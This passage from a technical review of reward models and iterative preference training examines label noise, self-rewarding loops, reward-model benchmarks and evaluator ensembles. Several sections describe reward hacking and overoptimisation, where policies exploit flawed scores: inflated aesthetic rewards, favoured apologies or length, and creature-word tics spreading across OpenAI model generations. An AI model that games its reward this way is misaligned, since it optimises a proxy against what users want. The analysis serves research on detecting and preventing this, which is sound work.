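With 70% of the labels flipped, the policy got worse in every round, as the derivation predicts, because most of the labels were wrong. The 10% result is more surprising. Random flips at that rate should weaken the training signal without reversing it, but the third round undid part of the second round's gain. The policy trained without flips kept improving, so the wrong labels probably contributed to the decline, although the policy may also have begun to fit individual mistakes.

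The last column shows the paper's remedy, a merged reference that averages the weights of the policies so far in proportions learned from preference data. It raised the third-round win rate by 8.7 points with 10% flips and by 6.9 points with no flips, so most of the benefit can't come from protection against flipped labels. The comparison also left out the simplest alternative, keeping the starting model as the reference throughout.

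### Outputs that become training data

Developers often fine-tune a new model on responses saved from its predecessor. Restarting from clean weights doesn't remove an error in that data. Whether the error grows depends on how the developer selects the responses. If a new model perfectly imitates an unfiltered sample in which 2% of responses have some feature, 2% of its own responses will have it too. If a filter is twice as likely to keep responses with the feature as those without it, the odds of a response having the feature double with each generation. The share rises from 2% to about 40% after five generations, even without a preference loss or reference model.

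Roe and colleagues' experiments with plain fine-tuning fit the unfiltered case. In each cycle, the researchers restarted from the initial model and trained it to imitate the responses of the previous cycle's model. Traits mostly faded or stayed about the same, and with enough data one persisted for 20 cycles without growing. In a version where the models wrote free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. When the researchers repeated one run in which a trait had grown, using the same seeded model and ten different random seeds, the trait grew in none of the repeats.

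*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that a model retrained repeatedly on outputs selected for high reward moves towards the highest-reward responses, while the variance of its rewards collapses. If the reward model is flawed, the same process maximises the flawed score. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that the expected true reward can still reach its maximum despite some corruption in the selection, but may oscillate and miss it if the corruption makes the selection negatively correlated with what users want.

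OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how such an error can pass through several generations of models. The company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. The increase was larger after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the words were concentrated in responses written in "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses.

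OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. That percentage measures how consistent the bias was across datasets, not how large it was. Like the bonus in the worked example, the bias was a systematic preference for a feature nobody intended to reward.

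The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so a habit learned under one instruction can spread to the others.

The habit could then pass to later models through saved outputs. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded examples contained creature words, the words became more common in rollouts, and some rollouts were used as fine-tuning data. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

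In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered those words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them. The company doesn't report training a model with and without the affected data, so it's unclear how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from reused outputs.

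### A judge that shares the policy's weights

In self-rewarding training, an update that changes how the model writes responses also changes how it judges them. For example, a model that has learned to write unsafe answers may also become more likely to approve them, and its next set of labels will then contain more errors.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, separated this effect from the direct harm of wrong labels. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to answer questions safely. The model sampled five answers to each prompt, judged them, and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. Using GPT-5's judgments as the gold standard, they measured *answer quality* by GPT-5's average rating and *judge fidelity* by how often the model's verdicts on its own answers matched GPT-5's. Answer quality started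 at 89.9% and judge fidelity at 84.8%.

To lower the fidelity, they flipped a share of the model's correct verdicts in the first round. They then split the training into two branches that had the same first update. In one branch, the current policy judged its own answers in the later rounds. In the other, a frozen copy of the initial model judged the new policy's answers. After the first round, the researchers flipped no more labels. By the end of the third round, answer quality had fallen further, by these amounts:

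| Initial judge fidelity | Further loss, judge changes with the policy | Further loss, judge frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | 1.6 points | at most 0.1 |
| 76.3% | 7.2 points | at most 0.1 |
| 72.1% | 12.8 points | 0.1 |
| 67.8% | 9.2 points | 0.4 |
| 17.0% | 48.8 points | 6.0 |

The losses don't rise smoothly as fidelity falls, so the gap between the two columns is more informative than any single figure. At 72.1% fidelity, answer quality fell by 13.3 points over all three rounds with the changing judge. The first update accounts for only about half a point of that, and almost all the damage came later, from labels that nobody had flipped. The frozen judge's result is consistent with the analysis of random flips, since a modest number of wrong labels did little harm when the errors could not affect later labels.

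How accurate the judge must be depends on the model. With no labels flipped, the eight-billion-parameter model improved. A three-billion-parameter model, which began with a fidelity of 71.8%, worsened in every round, and its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. It improved only when Zhu and colleagues corrected at least about 30% of its wrong verdicts.

These results seem to conflict with the evidence on stale reward models, where a fixed reward model lost accuracy and updating it helped. But the updates in the D2PO experiments added new gold labels, while Zhu and colleagues' changing judge received no new information about which answers were safe. It changed only because the policy had trained on its earlier verdicts. The frozen judge also had only three rounds to become stale, and in a run without flipped labels, its fidelity on the new policies' answers stayed at 84.8%.

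When no labels were flipped, the changing judge's fidelity rose to 91.1%, and the final answer quality was 92.2%, compared with 91.5% for the frozen judge. Shared weights can therefore spread improvements as well as errors. In these experiments, freezing the judge lowered answer quality by less than a point when no labels were flipped, but avoided a loss of about 13 points when 15% of the correct labels had been flipped.

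### Why self-rewarding can still work

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a more optimistic theory. It proves that over repeated rounds, the influence of a poor initial model shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples per round. This doesn't rule out compounding labelling errors, because the theory counts a policy as successful on a prompt if it gives a high probability to its own most likely response, even if that response is wrong.

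The reason is the reward, which is the response's log-probability under the current policy. With the reference reset every round, the formula for the ideal policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\, e^{\log \pi_t/\beta} = \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round raises the probabilities to a power greater than one and rescales them. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a question has two possible answers, one correct and one wrong. If the policy starts by giving one answer 60% and the other 40%, three ideal rounds raise the first to 96% whether or not it is correct, and either outcome meets the theory's definition of success.

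The proof also requires that the set of models under consideration contain the ideal policy. In every round, the policy's most likely response must be clearly more likely than any other and have a probability above some minimum. Short answers can meet the last condition, but long ones rarely do. If the most likely next token has a probability of 50% at each of 100 positions, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. With a minimum that low and a realistic number of examples, the bound on the failure rate is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The theory explains how a model can become more certain of short answers that it already favours, but it doesn't apply directly to Zhu and colleagues' experiments, where the model gave explicit verdicts on safety.

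Experiments with rewards derived from a model's own confidence support this narrower reading. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that uses such rewards instead of checking against known answers. Every method it tested improved the model at first and later made it worse. Training on the majority answer initially matched training on the true answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The early gains came from problems on which the model's confidence was a good guide to correctness.

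A self-rewarding model may label the same pair of responses differently depending on how its preference is measured. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds on its own labels. They then compared the preferences it gave when prompted to judge responses with those given by its implicit reward. On newly generated pairs, the two disagreed 50% of the time in the first round and 52% in the third. If their errors were independent, this rate of disagreement would mean that at least one of them was no better than chance. The proposed remedy trains the two to agree and uses only the pairs on which they do. This improved the policy, but because both preferences come from the same weights, they can also agree when both are wrong.

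Self-judging can also turn chance differences into lasting ones. In a small exploratory project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a two-billion-parameter model rate its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria and used the ratings as rewards. All 60 runs started from the same model but ended with very different ones. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated words, and another declared that its answer deserved full marks. Random errors in different rounds would partly cancel with an independent judge, but when the model rates itself, an early chance difference can change its later ratings.

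A changing judge can work better if its training labels don't come from its own scores. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained three models together: one that sets tasks, one that answers them and a separate judge. They updated the judge on pairs of responses, assuming in advance which was better based on how each was produced. They assumed that an answer from the model trained to answer was better than one from the model trained only to set tasks, and that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks was better than one the same model wrote in a single attempt.

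With these labels, the system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the comparison methods declined after two. Updating the judge also gave better overall results than freezing it. The labels still depend on the assumed order being right. If answers assembled from subtasks are usually longer, for example, the judge could learn to prefer longer answers, and each new round of pairs would reinforce that preference.

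## Whether accuracy on test pairs predicts a better-trained policy

Developers choosing between reward models can rarely train a policy with each one, so they use benchmarks instead. These measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses that someone has already judged. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between that accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with the reward model.

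### What a benchmark score averages away

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In the first five areas, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model earns a point for scoring the correct one highest, so guessing would earn 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the six areas, so the 160 prompts with precise instructions count as much as the 450 on safety.

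Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench. Some of the drop comes from the format, because picking the correct response from four is harder than picking it from two. If every correct response were better than every wrong one by the same margin and the scoring error were random, a reward model that gets 75% of pairs right would pick the correct response from four only about 54% of the time.

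Accuracy doesn't show which errors a reward model makes. In the heat pump example, a reward model with random error and one with a bonus for length both ordered 75% of random pairs correctly, but only the second pushed the policy towards longer answers.

Accuracy on test pairs also doesn't show how well a reward model judges the responses of one particular policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained one reward model on other models' responses and another on responses from the policy they planned to train. The first ordered 76% of pairs correctly on other models' responses but only 59% on the policy's own. The second ordered 63% correctly on other models' responses and 66% on the policy's own. The first would therefore have scored higher on a benchmark built from other models' responses, even though it was less accurate on the policy's.

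Accuracy also doesn't measure the distance between scores. *RewardBench 2* makes an exception for its 102 questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these questions, a reward model gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-$n$ selection. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. The average quality of a reward model's picks correlated with its benchmark score at 0.87.

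They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, and measured the resulting policies on nine tests. The language model's average score was 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy and prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three matched but weak | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
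| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the weak reward models but couldn't rank the good ones. Among the nine in the first row, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had no consistent effect on the policy, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The highest-scoring of all 17 reward models was also the best at best-of-16 selection, but the policy trained with it improved by only 0.4 points.

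That reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but was trained differently afterwards. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy, and advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. The same mismatched reward models also scored well on three other benchmarks. It is less clear why the mismatch does so much damage. The researchers found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model, but didn't show that this causes the failures.

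The flat first row may also hide differences between reward models, because Malik and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint. A reward model that led to early overoptimisation could therefore look as good as one that stayed reliable throughout.

*R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar benchmark results, both language models that write out their judgments. It used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, while the other collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), larger reward models trained better chat policies, but a higher RewardBench score didn't guarantee a better policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model pushed the policy towards longer responses, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable.

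### Accurate scores that barely differ

Razin and colleagues offer one explanation for why accuracy is not enough. Policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO make a response more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. If every response scores close to the average, the policy hardly changes, even if the scores rank the responses perfectly.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good, a fair or a bad explanation, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, in the right order. Another scores them 0.9, 0 and 0.3, which puts the bad explanation above the fair one. In the first step of training with the simplest form of policy gradient, the second reward model raises the policy's true reward 30 times as fast as the first.

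The relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across responses sampled from the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

$$c \cdot \mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$$

where $c$ depends on the policy and the training settings. Reducing the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance, so the researchers put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if it saves its large differences for responses that the policy seldom writes. The same reward model can therefore teach one policy quickly and another slowly.

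To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six reward models. Five had learned from different mixtures of the policy's responses and other models' responses, and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The researchers made the sixth by compressing the gold reward's scores without changing their order, so its accuracy was 100% but its variance was 0.11.

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward more slowly than less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward directly. After one pass, the improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

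The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately flattened reward model, and Razin and colleagues caution that high accuracy is not always a bad sign. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, because low accuracy can send training in the wrong direction rather than just slowing it, as low variance does. With the imperfect reward models, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could then fall.

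### Errors that do no harm, or even help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines how each reward model error affects policy gradient training. One of its simulations can be illustrated with a policy that writes explanations of heat pumps. The policy writes an excellent explanation 5% of the time, an adequate one 50% of the time, and each of three poor ones 15% of the time. The true reward is 1 for the excellent explanation, 0.8 for the adequate one and −1 for each poor one, so the policy's average reward is zero.

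Training on these true rewards at first makes the excellent explanation less likely. The push on each response is its probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. This comes to 0.05 for the excellent explanation and 0.40 for the adequate one. The adequate explanation gains so much probability that the excellent one loses some, and the policy can keep producing mostly the adequate one for a long time.

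The effect of a scoring error depends on where it falls:

- If a poor explanation scores 1.2, above the excellent one, training moves towards it. This is the familiar harmful error.
- If a poor explanation scores 0.8, the excellent one still ranks first. But the policy writes the poor one three times as often, so training can stall around it. This error is harmful too.
- If a poor explanation scores −0.5 instead of −1, it is still below average and still loses probability. The error is benign.
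- If the reward model overrates an explanation that the policy writes once in a million times, the error has almost no effect at first and is also benign.
- If the adequate explanation scores −1, only the excellent one is above average, and it becomes more likely from the first step. This error is beneficial.

The fourth case seems to conflict with the evidence that training can make rare, overrated responses common, but the difference is the length of training. In the proof by Shang and colleagues, the probability below which a response counts as safely rare shrinks exponentially as training continues, so an error that is benign in a short run may not be benign in a long one.

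The beneficial case depends on the policy learning about each response separately. If the excellent and adequate explanations are similar, as two explanations of a heat pump probably would be, learning to write the adequate one can also make the excellent one more likely, so the stall may never happen.

The researchers did find stalling in a real language model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to follow two formatting rules at once, one of which it already followed much more often than the other. With half credit for each rule, the policy could learn the easier rule and ignore the harder one. When it received credit only for following both, it could learn both, but in about half of those runs it learned neither.

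### Counting only the errors that matter

Shang and colleagues used this theory to define *harm-aware accuracy*. It forgives a ranking mistake if the worse response still scores below the average for the policy's own responses. They trained four small policies with each of 13 public reward models and measured how much each policy's gold reward rose. Their results give the following rank correlations between a reward model's accuracy and that improvement, where 1 would mean that accuracy put the reward models in exactly the right order:

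| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −0.11 | about 0.4 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Harm-aware accuracy improved prediction for the two Llama policies and made little or no difference for the others. With only 13 reward models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.29, so even the gains for Llama are uncertain. Shang and colleagues measured these accuracies on the prompts used in training. When they used *RewardBench 2* instead, accuracy predicted the results much less well, and the correlations were negative.

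A reward model's effect can depend heavily on the policy it trains. InternLM2, a small reward model that ordered 83% of the training pairs correctly, improved the OLMo policy the most of the 13 reward models. But it made the smaller Llama policy so much worse that a GPT judge preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's less than 1% of the time. For the larger Llama policy, the reward model with the lowest *RewardBench 2* score (30.6) led to a 77% win rate against the original model, compared with 68% for the highest-scoring one (84.1).

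### What carries over to DPO

Razin et al. and Shang et al. studied policy gradient methods, where the size of a score affects the update. Iterative DPO uses scores only to choose and label pairs.

Low reward variance therefore does not directly harm DPO, and the flattened reward model would produce the same pairs as the gold reward. Razin and colleagues similarly prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-$n$ selection, however close together its scores are. Real reward models are less protected from the effects of low variance, because a small random error can reverse a label when scores are close together.

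The distinction between harmful, benign and beneficial errors applies only partly to DPO. Suppose the policy writes eight heat pump explanations and the developer pairs the best-scored with the worst-scored. A poor explanation that scores above the excellent one becomes the chosen response whenever it appears, so this error is just as harmful. Scoring a poor explanation −0.5 instead of −1 can only change which poor explanation is rejected. The explanation that the policy writes once in a million times will probably not appear among the 160,000 responses in a round with 20,000 prompts.

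The beneficial error can become harmful in DPO. If the reward model scores the adequate explanation at −1.01, just below the poor ones at −1, the gap of 0.01 has almost no effect in policy gradient training. But 66% of groups of eight contain no excellent explanation, and in nearly all of those, DPO would take a poor explanation as the chosen response and an adequate one as the rejected response. Shang and colleagues didn't test their categories on DPO, so this is only an inference from the example's arithmetic.

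The chosen response in each DPO pair is the best of $n$, so the 0.87 correlation Malik and colleagues found for best-of-$n$ selection is probably a better guide to the first round of DPO than their PPO results. It is a weaker guide to later rounds, when the policy's responses have changed. None of these experiments shows whether DPO also performs worse when the reward model and policy come from different lines of models.

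*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested how well benchmark measures of reward models predicted the ranking of DPO-trained policies by votes on a public comparison site. Measures of how well a reward model ranks whole language models, instead of individual responses, had almost no correlation with those votes. The paper also notes that people don't always prefer correct responses, so a reward model that is good at spotting correct answers may not produce the policy that people like best.

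A more direct test is to train a policy with the reward model. *WildReward* did this with an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy and 20,000 prompts. DPO brought almost no improvement when the responses were sampled before training (offline), but it did improve the policy when they were sampled during training (online). The paper recommends testing reward models with online DPO. A reward model that appears useless in an offline test may have had too little influence on the policy.

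### Explicit and implicit reward models

Experiments that change only the source of the labels in iterative DPO show that reward model quality matters, even though benchmark scores are only weakly linked to the trained policy's performance.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared an ordinary, or *explicit*, reward model with the implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO, both learned from the same preference data. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate. On other datasets, the explicit reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons, with a mean advantage of three percentage points and a maximum of seven.

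They then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.1% after offline DPO. With labels from the implicit reward, it rose to 11.0% after the first round and 11.1% after the second; with labels from the explicit reward model, it rose to 13.6% and then 13.9%. A modest difference in accuracy on unfamiliar data came with a clear difference in win rate, nearly all of which appeared in the first round. But this was one small model, and its win rates are very low by current standards.

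*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* reached the same conclusion in a newer comparison with tighter controls. The explicit reward model and the DPO policy started from the same checkpoint and used the same data, optimiser and learning rate. The explicit model was better than the DPO policy's implicit reward at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. One reason may be that the implicit reward is more flexible. When the researchers flipped preference labels at random, the implicit reward could memorise all the labels, while the explicit reward model stayed at chance.

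The researchers also used each kind of reward to provide soft labels for offline training, and the explicit reward model again produced the better policy. In the paper's main test, mixing its soft labels with the original labels raised the win rate against the starting policy from 78.6% to 82.7%. Iterative DPO reached 84.3%, so better labels closed about 70% of the gap without any new responses. They closed only about 40% of the gap when the policy was compared with the dataset's preferred responses, which are harder to beat, so new responses seem to matter too.

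The strongest evidence in the paper comes from making the reward model worse. The researchers flipped some of the original preference labels, then used the flipped data both for offline DPO and to fit the explicit reward model for iterative DPO. These are the win rates against the starting policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters:

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterative, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
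|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.6% | 53.0% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 16.8% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO lost nearly all its advantage over offline DPO. With 45% flipped, offline DPO was still slightly better than the starting policy, but iterative DPO was far worse and declined with every round.

Purely random labels would have left the policy's win rate close to 50%. A win rate of 17% suggests that the reward model had learned to score worse responses higher. The flips in the original data were random, but once the reward model had fitted them, it made the same systematic mistakes on new responses in every round.

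## What reward on held-out prompts and from other reward models shows

Developers track a training run by plotting reward on held-out prompts, which the policy hasn't trained on. But papers use "held-out reward" for four different measurements, and a rising curve means something different for each.

| What the developer measures | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward model's score on new prompts | Gains that don't carry over to new prompts | Every error in the reward model itself |
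| A second reward model's score | Errors that only the training reward model makes | Errors that both make |
| A gold reward in a simulation | The whole gap between score and gold reward | Errors in the gold reward, and anything the simulation leaves out |
| People's judgments of the current policy's responses | Scoring errors on the responses now in use | Errors that people make too, and faults too rare for a small sample |

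### The same reward model on new prompts

If a policy learns tricks that work only on its training prompts, its score on new prompts will lag behind its score on the training prompts. When each round uses fresh prompts, as in the recipe of Dong and colleagues, the average score of the new rollouts is already a held-out score, provided the developer records it before the update.

Reward on held-out prompts can't reveal a mistake in the reward model. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy that learns to apologise will score higher on held-out prompts as well as training prompts.

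Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, use a comparison of reward on training and held-out prompts as a warning sign. They used GRPO to train three open models, with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. They sampled 4 or 16 answers per problem, ran each setting with two random seeds, and measured held-out reward every 100 steps. For both reward curves, they estimated the final plateau and how quickly the reward was closing the remaining distance to it. They divided the held-out rate by the training rate. A ratio near 1 means the two rewards are improving together, and one falling towards 0 means that only the training reward is still improving.

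With 4 answers per problem, the ratio for the two larger models stayed below 1 throughout training. The healthiest run used the smallest model with 16 answers per problem, and its ratio stayed near 1 for the middle 80% of training.

The ratio is a limited test of reward models. The experiments used a program to check each final answer instead of a learned reward model, so a low ratio meant that progress didn't carry over to new problems. If one learned reward model scored both sets of prompts, a policy that had learned to raise its score by apologising could keep a ratio of 1.

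The ratio also compares only how fast the two rewards approach their final levels, not how high those levels are. Suppose the training reward climbs from 40% towards 80%, the held-out reward climbs from 40% towards 50%, and both halve their remaining distance every 100 steps. The ratio is then exactly 1, although the held-out gain is only a quarter as large.

The estimates were also weakest where the warnings appeared, with 4 answers per problem. The fitted curves there explained only about 55% to 69% of the variation in held-out reward, partly because there were few measurements to fit. Late in training, the ratio is no longer meaningful because the training rate approaches zero.

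### How far to trust a second reward model

A second reward model can expose errors that the training reward model makes but the second does not. *MEND* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for image generators, reports a run that used an aesthetic score as the reward. That score rose from 5.2 to 9.7 while every other evaluator's scores collapsed.

Another run in the paper, which used the image reward model PickScore as its reward, shows a milder version. The first 50 updates raised PickScore by 2.5 points and the score from a separate reward model, HPSv3, by 9.5. The next 150 updates raised them by only 0.6 and 0.4. HPSv3 therefore gained 3.8 points per PickScore point in the first 50 updates, but only 0.65 in the next 150. Neither score fell, so a developer looking only for a drop would have missed the change.

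How much of a gain on a second reward model is real depends on how much its errors overlap with the training reward model's. In the heat pump example, each response's score is its quality plus a random error, both with a variance of 1. Suppose a second reward model's errors also have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, perhaps because both models learned from some of the same comparisons.

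Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive how much any measure $m$ improves when a policy trains ideally on a score $s$. The gain is a covariance across the starting policy's responses:

$$\Delta m = \mathrm{Cov}\left(m,\ \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{s/\beta}]}\right)$$

When $m$ and $s$ are jointly normal, this simplifies to $\mathrm{Cov}(m, s)/\beta$. As before, the training reward model's score rises by $2/\beta$ and quality by $1/\beta$. The second reward model's score, $s_2$, rises by

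$$\Delta s_2 = \frac{1+0.5}{\beta} = \frac{1.5}{\beta}$$

For each point gained on the training reward model, the second shows 0.75 and true quality rises 0.5. The second reward model has removed only half of the exaggeration. Other correlations give:

| Correlation between the two models' errors | Gain on the second reward model | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
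| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A developer can't correct for this using the scores alone. Suppose instead that quality has a variance of 1.5 and the two errors are independent, each with a variance of 0.5. Each score still has a variance of 2 and the two scores still have a covariance of 1.5, so the data would look the same, but now the 0.75 is entirely real. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves in general that an error common to all the evaluators could equally be part of true quality without changing any score. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels or an answer key.

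A second reward model is more informative when it shows no gain than when it shows a large one. If it shows no gain, quality probably hasn't improved much, unless the second model is itself stale and underrates new kinds of response. A large gain may be real or may come from an error that both reward models make.

The developer should also compare gains in reward rather than absolute scores, and put both reward models on a common scale, for example by dividing each gain by the standard deviation of that model's scores on the starting policy's responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant difference between the two models' scores is harmless.

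### Evidence that reward models share errors

The main early evidence comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). They pretrained five copies of a language model, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. These models performed almost equally well on ordinary test pairs. For summaries, the largest reward models, with three billion parameters, had a mean accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

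The differences appeared when one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries. Its average score rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for its picks. For each point gained on the selecting model, the picks gained 0.89 points on reward models from the same pretrained copy and 0.76 on those from other copies. The 0.76 is close to the 0.75 in the worked example, but this comparison didn't measure true quality, so it can't show how much of the 0.76 was real improvement.

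Even the reward models from different copies had learned from the same preference data. To test whether this mattered, Eisenstein and colleagues judged their trained policies with both a larger reward model fitted to the same data and a general language model that had never seen it. The policies showed more overoptimisation when the general model judged them, and their win rates fell as they moved further from their starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preferences can overestimate a policy's performance. The same concern applies to an earlier test by Bai and colleagues, who split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and used one for training and the other for measurement. Both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

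Using a second reward model built on a different base model removes one source of shared errors. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word-like token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while models built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. The difference appeared even between two models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, about 100,000 preference pairs mostly removed the difference between Gemma and Llama, but a similar difference between those models and ones built on Qwen remained.

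Two reward models built on Llama may therefore agree because they share that base. But a shared base doesn't guarantee shared preferences. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared Llama 3.1-70B with Hermes 3.1, a chat model built from the same base weights, and found a correlation of 0.05 between their preferences over 15 outcomes. Llama's correlation with DeepSeek, which has different weights, was 0.60. These are chat models, not reward models, and only one pair shares a base, but the results suggest that later training can outweigh the base and that models from different developers can still agree closely.

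Choosing a more accurate second reward model may not make its errors more independent of the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that this agreement was higher between more accurate models.

### Testing with an ensemble

A developer can score responses with several reward models and look at both their average and their disagreement. If $J$ reward models have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of $c$ between any two, the variance of the error in their average is

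$$\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,c$$

If four reward models have errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores reduces the error variance to 0.625 times that of one model, the same as averaging 1.6 models with independent errors. Adding more reward models cannot reduce it below 0.5 times. If the policy trains on the average of the four, each point of reward it gains includes 0.62 points of quality, compared with 0.5 for one reward model and a limit of 0.67 as more are added.

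Afrin and Shihab estimated that a group of four real evaluators was worth about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure could be higher, because they measured errors against another learned evaluator, and random noise in that evaluator looks exactly like an error that all four make. Two candidates for that reference evaluator, from different model families, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so a developer could reach opposite conclusions about open-ended responses depending on which one they used.

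Disagreement among reward models reveals only the errors that differ between them, so low disagreement does not show that they are reliable. If the correlation in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average disagreement among the four reward models falls by 80%, but the error variance of their average rises from 0.625 to 0.925.

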